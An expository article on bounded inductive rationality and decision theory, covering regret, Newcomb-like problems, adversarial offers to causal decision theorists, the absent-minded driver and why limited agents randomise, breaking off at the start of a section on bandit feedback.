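# Bounded inductive rationality: how a limited agent should learn to choose, and when it should randomise

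## The problem: choosing well without being able to compute everything

Bounded inductive rationality is a theory of how an agent with limited computing power should learn to choose over a long series of decisions. It belongs to decision theory, the study of which choices are rational given what an agent wants and believes, and borrows from machine learning and game theory. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) developed it in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* for agents that cannot work out everything that follows from what they know, and whose environment may include predictions of what they will do.

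The name adds "inductive" to "bounded rationality", a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s for his proposal to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with an agent that has the information and computing capacity of real organisms. "Inductive" refers to learning from experience. The theory concerns what an agent comes to do over many decisions and requires little of any single decision.

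### Choosing in rounds

The agent chooses in rounds. In round $t$ it sees a finite set of options, picks one, $c_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The set of options may change from round to round and may even depend on what the agent chose earlier. An option can be a sum of money, a bet, a move in a game, a lottery or a coin-flip between acts. For example, "toss a coin and take the left box on heads" is a single option if it is in the set.

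The agent tries to get the highest reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds, so it doesn't invest or build a reputation. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately assign a reward only to the option the agent takes. Most of the neighbouring literature, which is on "multi-armed bandits" (named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines), assumes that the untaken options also have rewards, which the agent doesn't see.

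A policy is a rule that sets the probability with which an agent picks each act. A pure policy puts all the probability on one act, while a mixed policy spreads it over several, for instance 70% on one and 30% on another.

The standard measure of an uncertain option is its expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values a result. If an option $P$ leads to the results $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, its expected utility is

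$$V(P)=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i).$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares two bets. The first has even chances of losing €10 and winning €20; the second has the same stakes but a two-in-three chance of losing. If utility is simply money, the first bet is worth €5 and the second is worth nothing. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent whose preferences between such bets meet three conditions will choose as if it were maximising expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Roughly, the agent must rank all bets consistently, must not value any outcome infinitely more than another, and must not change its preference between two bets when the same third bet is mixed into both. In this section, utility is the reward, so an option's expected utility is the reward it pays on average.

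Regret scores an agent afterwards. Suppose, as the bandit literature does, that every option $a$ has a definite reward $r_t(a)$ in every round, taken or not. After $T$ rounds the regret is

$$R_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(c_t),$$

that is, what the best single option would have earned if the agent had stuck to it throughout, minus what the agent did earn. Here are three rounds with two options:

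| Round | Option A pays | Option B pays | Agent takes | Agent earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | A | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | A | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | B | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.9 | | 1.6 |

The best fixed option is B, with 1.9, so the regret is 0.3, or 0.1 per round. Regret is measured against the best fixed option, not the best possible sequence. An agent that took A, then B, then B would have earned 2.4, for a regret of −0.5. If the options change from round to round, the comparison is with a fixed rule for choosing. An agent whose average regret per round goes to zero is Hannan consistent.

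The formula treats the table of rewards as fixed. For a round where the agent took A, it uses the table's reward of 0.3 for B and ignores how the table might have differed if the agent usually took B. This doesn't matter when the rewards depend on the weather, but it can matter a great deal when they are set by someone who predicts the agent's choices.

### A bet on a digit of π

Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent with two options. One pays the value of the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. The other pays 0.6 for certain.

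The problem is trivial in Bayesian decision theory, which combines expected-utility maximisation with probabilities that the agent updates on evidence. The agent should calculate the digit, take the bet if the digit is 1, and take the 0.6 otherwise. The digit follows from the definition of π, and the rules of probability give every logical or mathematical truth probability 1, so a Bayesian agent cannot be unsure about the digit in the way it can be unsure about whether it will rain tomorrow. The theory therefore assumes logical omniscience, which means that the agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows.

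No real agent can follow the advice. *The Computation of Previously Inaccessible Digits of π² and Catalan's Constant* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2013) describes a shortcut, a formula discovered in 1997 that gives binary digits of π from any starting position without computing the earlier ones. Takahashi (2016) used a formula of this kind to compute the $10^{17}$-th hexadecimal digit, or roughly the $4\times10^{17}$-th bit, since each hexadecimal digit is four bits. This took 320 hours on 512 nodes of a supercomputer. Even if the running time grew only in proportion to the position, the same machines would need about $10^{81}$ years to compute the bit in the bet.

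The sensible choice still seems clear, because if the digit is as unpredictable to the agent as a fair coin, the bet is worth 0.5, which is less than 0.6. The digits of π computed so far look random. Razeto and Rossi (2026), in *Can π generate itself?*, cut the 314 trillion known decimal digits into blocks, read each block as a point in a square and counted the points that fell inside a quarter circle. With truly random points, that count gives an estimate of π. The digits of π gave 3.14159313, about 1.4 standard errors from the true value. This evidence covers only decimal digits from the early part of the expansion, and it doesn't prove that π is normal, meaning that every block of digits turns up with the frequency chance would give it. Razeto and Rossi knew of no such proof in August 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Normality of mathematical constants* lists the question as open for every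 base.

Even normality would not guarantee that the digits are hard to predict. The number 0.123456789101112…, made by writing the whole numbers one after another, is normal in base 10, and anyone can predict its digits. The case for taking the 0.6 rests on the assumption that no procedure the agent has the resources to run can guess the digit better than chance. This is plausible, but Oesterheld and colleagues did not know whether anybody could guess the $n$-th digit better than chance in fewer than about $n$ steps. The standard theory has no way to express such an assumption.

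The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the Bayesian theory, described this difficulty in 1967 with a similar example. A person who had to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, but suspected that doing so would lead to paradox.

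The same difficulty arises in problems other than computing digits of π. Planning the shortest round trip through many cities is computationally hard, as is planning in many two-player games, and the safety of a particular encryption method may depend on an unproved mathematical claim. Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory can give the right odds for each such claim straight away, or the best use of ten hours on a given computer, so they set a weaker requirement. An agent that meets a long series of bets on remote digits must come to treat them as even-money bets, if the digits are unpredictable to it, but it need not start out that way. The decisions therefore come in rounds, so that the agent has time to learn.

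### When the rewards depend on the chooser

The Simplified Adversarial Offer, also from Oesterheld and colleagues, differs from the bet on a digit of π because the payment depends on which agent is choosing. One option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same decision, chooses the certain 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that the agent is deterministic, logically omniscient, and always takes the option worth more. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should know its own act, because what a program outputs is a logical fact. If the agent is going to take the sure 1/2, it knows that the other option is worth 1, and takes that instead. If it is going to take the other option, it knows that option is worth 0, and takes the sure 1/2. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such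 agent. With the digit of π, the standard theory gave advice that nobody had the computing power to follow, but here even unlimited computing power would not help. Demski and Garrabrant warn that agents that are not logically omniscient can run into the same trouble.

The offer simplifies one in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), where the stakes are money. A seller offers two boxes at \$1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put \$3 into each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right three times in four, so the box the buyer takes holds money one time in four, and a purchase loses $1-0.25\times3=0.25$ dollars on average. An option can therefore be worth less because the agent takes it, even when the predictor is only fairly accurate.

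Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the oldest and best known of the family. A transparent box holds \$1,000. An opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box. Causal decision theory, on which an agent should weigh only the effects of its act, favours two-boxing, because the choice can't change what is in the opaque box and taking both always yields \$1,000 more. Evidential decision theory, on which an agent should treat its act as evidence about the world, favours one-boxing, because people who one-box nearly always find the million.

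For agents that may randomise, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use a version in which the predictor knows the probabilities in the agent's policy. Let $p$ be the probability of one-boxing. With probability $p$ the opaque box holds 10, and otherwise it is empty; the transparent box always holds 5. One-boxing therefore pays $10p$ on average, and two-boxing pays $15p+5(1-p)=5+10p$. (The rewards run from 0 to 15. Dividing by 15 brings them into the range from 0 to 1 and changes nothing in the comparison.)

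| Probability of one-boxing, $p$ | One-boxing pays on average | Two-boxing pays on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |

In every row, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing. Yet an agent that always two-boxes ends up in the top row and gets 5, while an agent that always one-boxes ends up in the bottom row and gets 10. Which choice is better therefore depends on whether we compare payoffs within a row or between rows, and criteria for rational choice differ in which comparison they use.

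A Newcomblike problem is a decision whose rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice or policy. Bell and colleagues expect rewards to often depend at least partly on such predictions when others know how an agent tends to behave. Their example is a self-driving car that randomly picks a careful or an aggressive style each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and a trial of the two styles presumably favours careful driving. But once people know that a whole fleet drives carefully, they start to cut in front of its cars, which makes careful driving slower and less safe than the trial suggested.

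### What the predictor knows about the coin

If an agent chooses by flipping a coin, a predictor who knows its program may know only the probabilities, or may also know how the coin will land. Suppose the agent flips a fair coin between the two options of the Simplified Adversarial Offer. If the predictor foresees the flip, the risky option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, and the agent averages $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot0=\tfrac14$. If the predictor instead runs the program once with a separate coin, the risky option pays 1 with probability $\tfrac12$ when the agent takes it, and the average rises to $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$.

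Newcomb's problem also changes if the predictor foresees the act itself without error, because one-boxing then pays 10 and two-boxing pays 5 whatever $p$ is. Bell and colleagues observe that most statements of the problem are of this kind, with a predictor of fixed accuracy and an agent that has no unpredictable coin. They consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, whose source code may reveal the probabilities of their actions but not which action will be drawn.

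An agent randomises independently if whatever sets its rewards cannot predict the outcome. Artificial agents can nearly always do this in practice, according to Oesterheld and colleagues. To predict the outcome, an adversary would need the source code, the exact state of the machine and the exact content of any random input, such as a video stream. But the decision to toss a coin is still as predictable as any other decision, as Oesterheld and Conitzer note, and a predictor may reward or punish the agent for making it.

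There are four competing approaches to such problems. An expected-utility maximiser assigns each option an average reward given its beliefs and chooses the option with the highest. A regret minimiser aims to do at least as well, in the long run, as the best fixed alternative would have done on the same rewards, and it randomises to achieve this. An agent built on logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, keeps revising them, and uses them to estimate what each act would yield. It occasionally forces itself to explore an act that looks worse. A boundedly rational inductive agent, which Oesterheld and colleagues propose, considers hypotheses that each recommend an option and predict a reward for it. The agent tests the hypotheses that predict more than it expects, and trusts those whose predicted rewards are borne out.

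## The expected-utility view: a coin never beats the best single act

An expected-utility maximiser has no use for a coin except to break a tie. The proof is short. Let the agent give probability $p(s)$ to each possible state of the world $s$, and let $U(a,s)$ be the utility of act $a$ in that state. Act $a$ is then worth $V(a)=\sum_s p(s)\,U(a,s)$, and a policy $\delta$ that picks each act with probability $\delta(a)$ is worth

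$$V(\delta)=\sum_s p(s)\sum_a \delta(a)\,U(a,s)=\sum_a \delta(a)\,V(a)\;\le\;\max_a V(a).$$

The expected utility of a mixed policy is the average of its acts' expected utilities, weighted by the probability of choosing each act, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If one act has an expected utility of 5 and another 3, choosing between them with a fair coin has an expected utility of 4. A mixed policy matches the best act only if every act it might pick is a best act, and then the agent could take any of them without the coin.

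The argument assumes that the mixing probabilities affect only which act the agent takes. In the formula, $\delta$ appears only as a weight, and $p(s)$ and $U(a,s)$ do not depend on $\delta$.

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, applies this reasoning to games, experiments and repeated choices. A Bayesian playing rock-paper-scissors has some opinion about the opponent. If rock seems slightly more likely than the other two moves, and those two seem equally likely, then always playing paper beats any mixture, including the equal mixture that game theorists often advise. A Bayesian medical researcher would assign patients to treatment or placebo in whichever way promises the most information, rather than at random to even out hidden differences between them. If two of four patients have the only trait that could matter, the researcher should put one of them in each group, whereas a random split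 into pairs would put both in the same group one time in three. A diner deciding whether to try new dishes can also do without a coin, because some plan for the whole series of meals is best given the diner's beliefs.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that every randomised method has a better non-random alternative, though the alternative takes more thought. In *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, Zollman (2020) considered various ways to justify choosing at random and concluded that it is hard to make sense of the practice without facing some difficult consequences.

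### When the payoff depends on the mixture

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors learns the player's probabilities before moving, but not the player's move. Score a win as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. A player who always makes the same move scores 0. By the proof, mixing the three moves equally should score the average of the three single-move scores, which is also 0, but its expected score is 1/2. The proof fails because the state of the world is the opponent's move, and its probability depends on $\delta$.

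An agent can still maximise expected utility by choosing between whole policies, and the best policy may well be mixed. But the agent can no longer calculate a policy's value by valuing each act separately and averaging.

Randomising can bring a real but tiny gain. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs three imperfect simulations of the chooser and goes by the majority. The chooser and the simulations all one-box with probability $p$, each with its own random draw. A majority of the simulations then one-boxes with probability $q=3p^2-2p^3$, and the chooser earns $1{,}000{,}000\,q+1{,}000\,(1-p)$ dollars on average. The best $p$ is about 0.99983, so the chooser should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. This earns an average of eight cents more than always one-boxing. A single simulation that two-boxes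 doesn't change the majority, so a very small chance of two-boxing barely lowers $q$.

### The absent-minded driver

Randomising can also help when nobody is predicting anything, if the agent forgets. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second exit on the highway takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he misses both he ends up at a motel, worth 1. He can't tell the exits apart and won't remember whether he has already passed one, so he needs a single rule for any exit he comes to.

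Always leaving the highway gives him 0, and always continuing gives him 1. If instead he continues with probability $p$, with a fresh toss at each exit, he can expect

$$(1-p)\cdot 0+p(1-p)\cdot 4+p^2\cdot 1=4p-3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p=2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Even a fair coin gives him 5/4, which is more than either pure policy.

The linearity argument still holds if he tosses a coin once, in the bar, to settle the rule for the whole trip. His expected payoff is then an average of 0 and 1. If he tosses at each exit instead, he may continue at the first and leave at the second, which neither of his pure policies allows. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following a 1957 result of Isbell, that a coin can beat every pure plan only when forgetting leaves the agent unable to tell apart two points on the same route.

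They also found what they considered a paradox. Suppose the driver can't randomise and has decided to continue at every exit. When he reaches one, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so he expects $\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot4=2$ from leaving, against 1 from the plan. He wants to change his mind, although he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach an exit. A coin doesn't remove the problem. With the best plan he reaches the second exit on two trips out of three, so at any exit he should give probability 0.6 to being at the first. If he uses that belief to choose a new $p$ for both exits, he chooses $p=1/3$ instead of $2/3$.

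Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. One way to see this is to let the driver choose only for the exit he is at, with his behaviour at the other exit fixed at $p=2/3$. Leaving is then worth $0.4\times4=1.6$, and continuing is worth $0.6\times(\tfrac13\cdot4+\tfrac23\cdot1)+0.4\times1=1.6$. The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves show that the best plan is stable if the driver counts as a series of separate decision-makers. But a tie gives him no positive reason to toss the coin either. The coin has value only when he compares whole policies while still at the bar.

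### Icard's two reasons to randomise

Icard argues that there are two good reasons to randomise, even when the payoffs don't depend on the mixture.

One reason to randomise applies to an agent that has run out of time to think. A footballer taking a penalty would do better with a good estimate of which way the goalkeeper will dive. If he can't form one, choosing at random gives him an even chance of picking the right side, and he may have no better option. More thought would have led to a definite choice, but he has no time for it. Icard calls this modest reason "banal but unassailable". The agent should use the best option it has found, which may happen to involve a coin.

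The other reason to randomise is limited memory, which matters even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Suppose a coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with equal chances, and an agent has to keep guessing which. The agent has only two internal states, one for each guess. Without randomness, the best it can do is guess "99%" until the first tails and "90%" from then on. Tails eventually turns up with either coin, so this agent is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, 57% after 200, and hardly more often than chance after 500. If it instead switches back from "90%" to "99%" with a probability of about 0.03 whenever it sees heads, it is right about 77% of the time after the first few dozen tosses, however long it runs. A result of Hellman and Cover from around 1970 shows that no two-state machine can do better.

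Icard gives a more everyday case, in which a driver meets 35 stop signs at empty junctions. At each one there is a 10% chance that a police officer is watching, and a ticket for not stopping costs 20. Stopping wears out the car faster and faster, so that $K$ stops cost $1.1^K$ in total. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip 3, at an expected cost of about 27.1, but a driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow it. For that driver, always stopping costs 28.1, while skipping each sign with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of about 27.4.

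This is consistent with the linearity argument, because the proof averages over policies that a limited agent may not have. A 1950 theorem of Harold Kuhn implies that, over a finite set of inputs, a machine that uses a coin behaves like a mixture of machines that don't, so one of those must do at least as well. But the machines in the mixture may need more memory. If the agent can use only machines of a fixed size, the randomising machine may do something that no mixture of the permitted machines without a coin can match.

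The advantage is specific to limits on memory. Icard reports that most complexity theorists expect coin flips to make no fundamental difference to which problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time.

Some animals seem to behave this way. In an experiment Icard describes, pigeons earned food by pecking a left and a right key in sequences that were as balanced as possible. When simple alternation or a repeated left-left-right-right was enough, the birds learned the pattern. When the best pattern was eight pecks long, none found it, and nearly all came to peck in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin flips. This is what one would expect of a learner that uses a pattern when it can hold one in memory, though it doesn't show that the pigeons were rational.

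### A maximiser with nothing to maximise

In all these cases the agent can say what each act is worth, but in the Simplified Adversarial Offer it can't do so consistently. Let $q$ be the probability the agent assigns to taking the sure 1/2. The risky option pays 1 exactly when the agent's program takes the sure 1/2, so the agent must value the risky option at $q$.

Oesterheld and colleagues point out a contradiction for a deterministic, logically omniscient agent. Its $q$ must be 1 or 0, but if the agent maximises expected utility, it then does the opposite of what $q$ implies.

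The contradiction arises only if the agent is deterministic, omniscient and a maximiser. An agent that isn't omniscient can set $q=0.3$ and take the sure 1/2 without contradiction, although it is badly wrong about itself. If it learns from seeing itself repeatedly take the sure 1/2, $q$ will rise past 1/2 and the risky option will start to look better. An agent that doesn't maximise can take the sure 1/2 every time, knowing that the other option would have paid 1.

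The remaining way out is to give up determinism. If the agent tosses a fair coin, and the predictor's run of the program uses a separate one, then $q=1/2$, both options are worth 1/2, and the agent's beliefs are correct. No other probability works, because the risky option is better whenever $q$ is above 1/2 and worse whenever it is below. The fair coin is therefore the only policy that decision theorists would call ratifiable. But by the linearity argument, an agent facing a tie may break it however it likes, so under expected utility it has no reason to toss the coin, even though no other policy keeps it consistent. If it breaks every such tie in favour of the sure 1/2, $q$ goes to 1 and the tie disappears.

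### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Oesterheld and Conitzer use the same difficulty to argue against causal decision theory. In their Adversarial Offer, two boxes are for sale at \$1 each, and buying one loses 25 cents on average. An evidential decision theorist sees buying a box as a sign that it is probably empty, and declines.

A causal decision theorist reasons that his choice cannot affect yesterday's prediction. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would take box 1 or box 2, and $p_0$ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The seller fills each box she expects him to leave, so he thinks box 1 contains money with probability $p_0+p_2$ and box 2 with probability $p_0+p_1$. These add up to $1+p_0$, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. A filled box holds \$3 and buying a box costs \$1, so he expects to gain at least $\tfrac12\times3-1=0.50$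 dollars by buying the box more likely to be filled. He therefore buys it, but he loses 25 cents on average.

The buyer can even lose money for certain. Suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can predict that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he sees that purchase as an outsider would, as an expected loss of 25 cents. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

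The seller doesn't need to predict people so well. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put \$2.10 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. The buyer values at least one box at \$1.05 or more, but gets only $0.45\times2.10\approx0.95$ dollars from a purchase on average. Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it lost, in about 2.2 million rounds against visitors.

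The buyer could instead choose a box by tossing a coin. If the seller can't foresee the toss, he finds the money at least half the time and gains at least 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer give several replies. A deterministic program can't choose unpredictably if the seller knows its source code. Even a buyer who has a coin never strictly prefers to toss it, because of the linearity argument. When the boxes seem equally good, causal decision theory allows him to toss the coin, but it also allows him to break the tie alphabetically, and then the seller can predict his choice. If she adds a cent to one box, it is no longer clear that he should be indifferent.

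If the seller can see whether the buyer tosses a coin, she can also punish him for it by emptying both boxes. Tossing then causes the boxes to be empty, so a causal decision theorist won't do it and faces the original offer again. If she only predicts whether he will toss, the trick is less reliable, since a buyer who expects empty boxes may decline to buy. These answers are strong objections to the claim that causal decision theory is safe whenever coins are available. They are less convincing to someone who doubts that sellers can often detect a coin-toss in the buyer's head, although Oesterheld and Conitzer find this no less realistic than predicting a deterministic choice.

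They also mention a solution that doesn't need a coin. The buyer could consider several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each purchase by whichever distribution gives it the lowest expected value. He would then decline to buy, and would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Judging the program and not the act

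Another response is to ask which program is best for the agent to run, rather than which act is best. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program its hardware could run would do better in the environment it faces. They contrast this with three older ideals. A perfectly rational agent always takes the act with the highest expected utility, which no physical agent can do outside trivial environments, because calculation takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the right act, but it may be like a chess program that takes $10^{50}$ times too long to move. An agent with metalevel rationality chooses the best combination of calculation and act for each decision, but choosing the calculations may be harder than the decision itself.

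Bounded optimality handles the cases above rather well. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a deterministic program that takes the sure 1/2 earns 1/2 and one that takes the risky option earns 0, so there is a best deterministic program and no contradiction. In the Adversarial Offer, a program that declines earns 0 and one that buys loses 25 cents. For the absent-minded driver, the best program tosses a coin that comes up "continue" two times in three.

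Bounded optimality is difficult to apply because somebody has to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian show how to do this for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. But for the bet on the remote digit of π, the best program depends on the digit. If the digit is 1, the best program takes the bet immediately, without calculating anything. A designer who doesn't know the digit can't identify that program, and would have to average over the possible digits. That requires probabilities for a mathematical fact, and the standard theory doesn't supply them. An outside observer can judge a limited agent by bounded optimality, but the agent can't use it when it has to choose.

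### Oracles that answer at random

Computer scientists can rescue the omniscient maximiser by letting it know the probabilities of its acts but not which act it will take. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number $p$. The program may consult the same oracle while it runs. The oracle must answer "yes" if the true probability is above $p$ and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

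This freedom makes the device possible. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always says "yes", the program always outputs 0, and if it always says "no", the program always outputs 1, so both answers would be wrong. If the oracle says "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where any answer is allowed.

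A maximiser in the Simplified Adversarial Offer has the same structure. It asks the oracle whether it takes the sure 1/2 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes the risky option if the answer is "yes". The oracle has to answer at random, so the agent takes each option half the time and its beliefs about itself are true. Consistency requires this randomness, which does not raise expected utility, so the linearity argument still holds. The predictor must not see which answer the agent received, or the risky option would pay 0 whenever the agent took it.

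Leike and colleagues prove that such oracles exist but that no program can compute one. A program can produce a series of approximations that converge on a reflective oracle, so an agent could stop at any point and use the latest one, but it would not know how far off it was. Leike and colleagues also show that the oracle doesn't guarantee learning. In an unknown environment, a Bayesian maximiser may avoid an act it believes to be dangerous and so never find out that the belief was mistaken. A limited agent has this problem too, and it also lacks an oracle.

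### Deliberation that ends in a coin-toss

Neal defends causal decision theory by looking at what its followers would do while they deliberate. His main example is a problem of Arif Ahmed's in which the opaque box holds \$100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, the agent must also bet on whether the predictor was right. A correct bet that the predictor was right wins \$25 and a mistaken one loses \$75; a bet that the predictor was wrong wins \$75 or loses \$25. Whatever the prediction, each strategy of betting "right" pays less than some strategy of betting "wrong", so a causal decision theorist who chooses a strategy for both stages compares two:

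| Strategy | Pays if the predictor expected one box | Pays if the predictor expected two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 |

Taking both boxes is better if the predictor probably expected the agent to take one. But as the agent leans towards taking both, it becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw this, and taking one box starts to look better. If it then leans towards taking one, taking both starts to look better again.

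Neal imagines a button that switches the agent's provisional choice between one box and two. A bell rings ten minutes before the end, and the choice becomes final at an unannounced moment after that. The agent keeps pressing the button, its beliefs stay close to the point where the two strategies are equally good, and it spends about half the time on each. From its own point of view the outcome is random, although it never decided to randomise. Neal concludes that banning randomisation would in effect ban causal reasoning, and that the problem can't exist without a predictor who simulates the agent's thoughts in detail. He suggests the same might be true of the Adversarial Offer but leaves this open.

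Neal's argument answers the complaint that a causal decision theorist has no reason to toss a coin, since the agent's own wavering takes the coin's place. It is less convincing for artificial agents. When a person last presses the button depends on things like stray thoughts and an uncomfortable chair, which no ordinary predictor can track. But anyone who knows a deterministic program's source code and inputs can run a copy and see where its wavering will stop. The argument also assumes that participants know the predictor's accuracy from the start and keep correctly revising the probabilities of their own choices until time runs out. An agent with limited computing power would have to learn that accuracy from earlier rounds, and the theory doesn't explain how.

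## The regret view: randomise so that no fixed alternative would have done better

An expected-utility maximiser needs a probability for everything that might affect its rewards. A regret minimiser can do without these probabilities, because some algorithms bring average regret down to zero whatever the rewards turn out to be, though they all have to randomise.

### Why a deterministic learner fails

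Suppose there are two options, and an opponent with a copy of the agent's program sets their rewards. If the program is deterministic, the opponent can run it to see which option the agent is about to take, then give that option a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. After $T$ rounds the agent has earned nothing. The rewards of the two options add up to $T$, so always taking the better one would have earned at least $T/2$, and the regret is at least $T/2$. This holds for any deterministic program, however clever. With $K$ options, the opponent can give a reward of 1 to every option except the one the agent takes, so the regret is at least $T(1-1/K)$. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses a randomised learner because no deterministic learner can keep its regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds against an opponent that adapts.

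This problem can arise without an opponent. One natural rule is to take whichever option has paid more so far. Suppose that in round 1 option B pays 1/2 and A pays nothing, and that from then on A pays 1 in even rounds and B pays 1 in odd rounds. An agent that starts with A and follows the rule never earns anything, because the leading option is always the one about to pay 0. Either option alone would have paid 1 about half the time. Li's thesis studied this kind of rule in repeated matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Playing against the opponent's past moves also fails on some sequences in that game.

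Independent randomisation helps because the opponent can no longer tell which option the agent will take. An agent that tosses a fair coin earns the average of the two rewards, which is 1/2 per round against the hostile opponent above. But a fair coin is a poor rule if A gives a reward of 1 in every round. The agent needs to shift its probabilities towards the options that have given high rewards, slowly enough that an opponent who knows the probabilities gains little from them.

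The statistician James Hannan proved in 1957 that this is possible. His player adds random noise to the tally of the opponent's past moves and chooses the best reply to the noisy tally. This player is Hannan consistent against every sequence of moves. The term comes from this result. Few people outside Hannan's circle of students knew the paper's details until the 1990s.

### Exponential weights

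Exponential weights is a simpler algorithm with the same property. It assumes that after each round the agent sees what every option paid, including those it didn't take. Every option starts with a weight of 1. In each round the agent draws an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and then multiplies each option's weight by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is what that option paid and $\eta$ is a learning rate. In symbols,

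$$p_t(a)=\frac{w_t(a)}{W_t},\qquad w_{t+1}(a)=w_t(a)\,e^{\eta r_t(a)},$$

where $W_t$ is the sum of the weights. With $\eta=1$, the three rounds that illustrated regret at the start go like this:

| Round | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of A | A pays | B pays | Agent earns on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2.23 | 1.35 | 0.62 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
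| 3 | 2.46 | 3.32 | 0.43 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.66 |

The agent earns 1.61 on average, against 1.9 for always taking B, so its expected regret is 0.29.

The proof of the general bound follows the total weight. Let $g_t$ be the agent's expected reward in round $t$, $G$ the sum of these over $T$ rounds, and $G_{\max}$ what the best fixed option earned. For any $r$ between 0 and 1, $e^{\eta r}\le 1+(e^\eta-1)r$. A round therefore multiplies the total weight by at most $1+(e^\eta-1)g_t$, which is at most $e^{(e^\eta-1)g_t}$. The total starts at $K$, so it ends no higher than $K e^{(e^\eta-1)G}$. It also can't end lower than the weight of the best option alone, which is $e^{\eta G_{\max}}$. Taking logarithms gives

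$$\eta\,G_{\max}\le \ln K+(e^\eta-1)\,G .$$

For $\eta\le1$, $e^\eta-1$ is at most $\eta+\eta^2$, and $G$ is at most $T$, so

$$G_{\max}-G\le \frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\eta T .$$

Setting $\eta=\sqrt{\ln K/T}$ makes the right-hand side $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$. Regret per round is then at most $2\sqrt{\ln K/T}$, which goes to zero.

The proof makes no assumption about where the rewards come from. They may even depend on the agent's probabilities, as long as they don't depend on the draw. Suppose the opponent always puts a reward of 1 on the option the agent is less likely to take, and 0 on the other. Over 100 rounds, with $\eta\approx0.083$, the agent's probabilities swing between 50–50 and about 48–52, and it earns 48.96 on average, compared with 50 for either fixed option. Over 10,000 rounds, with $\eta\approx0.0083$, it earns about 4,990, compared with 5,000. A deterministic program would earn nothing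 against an opponent that could foresee its choices.

### Learning from the chosen option alone

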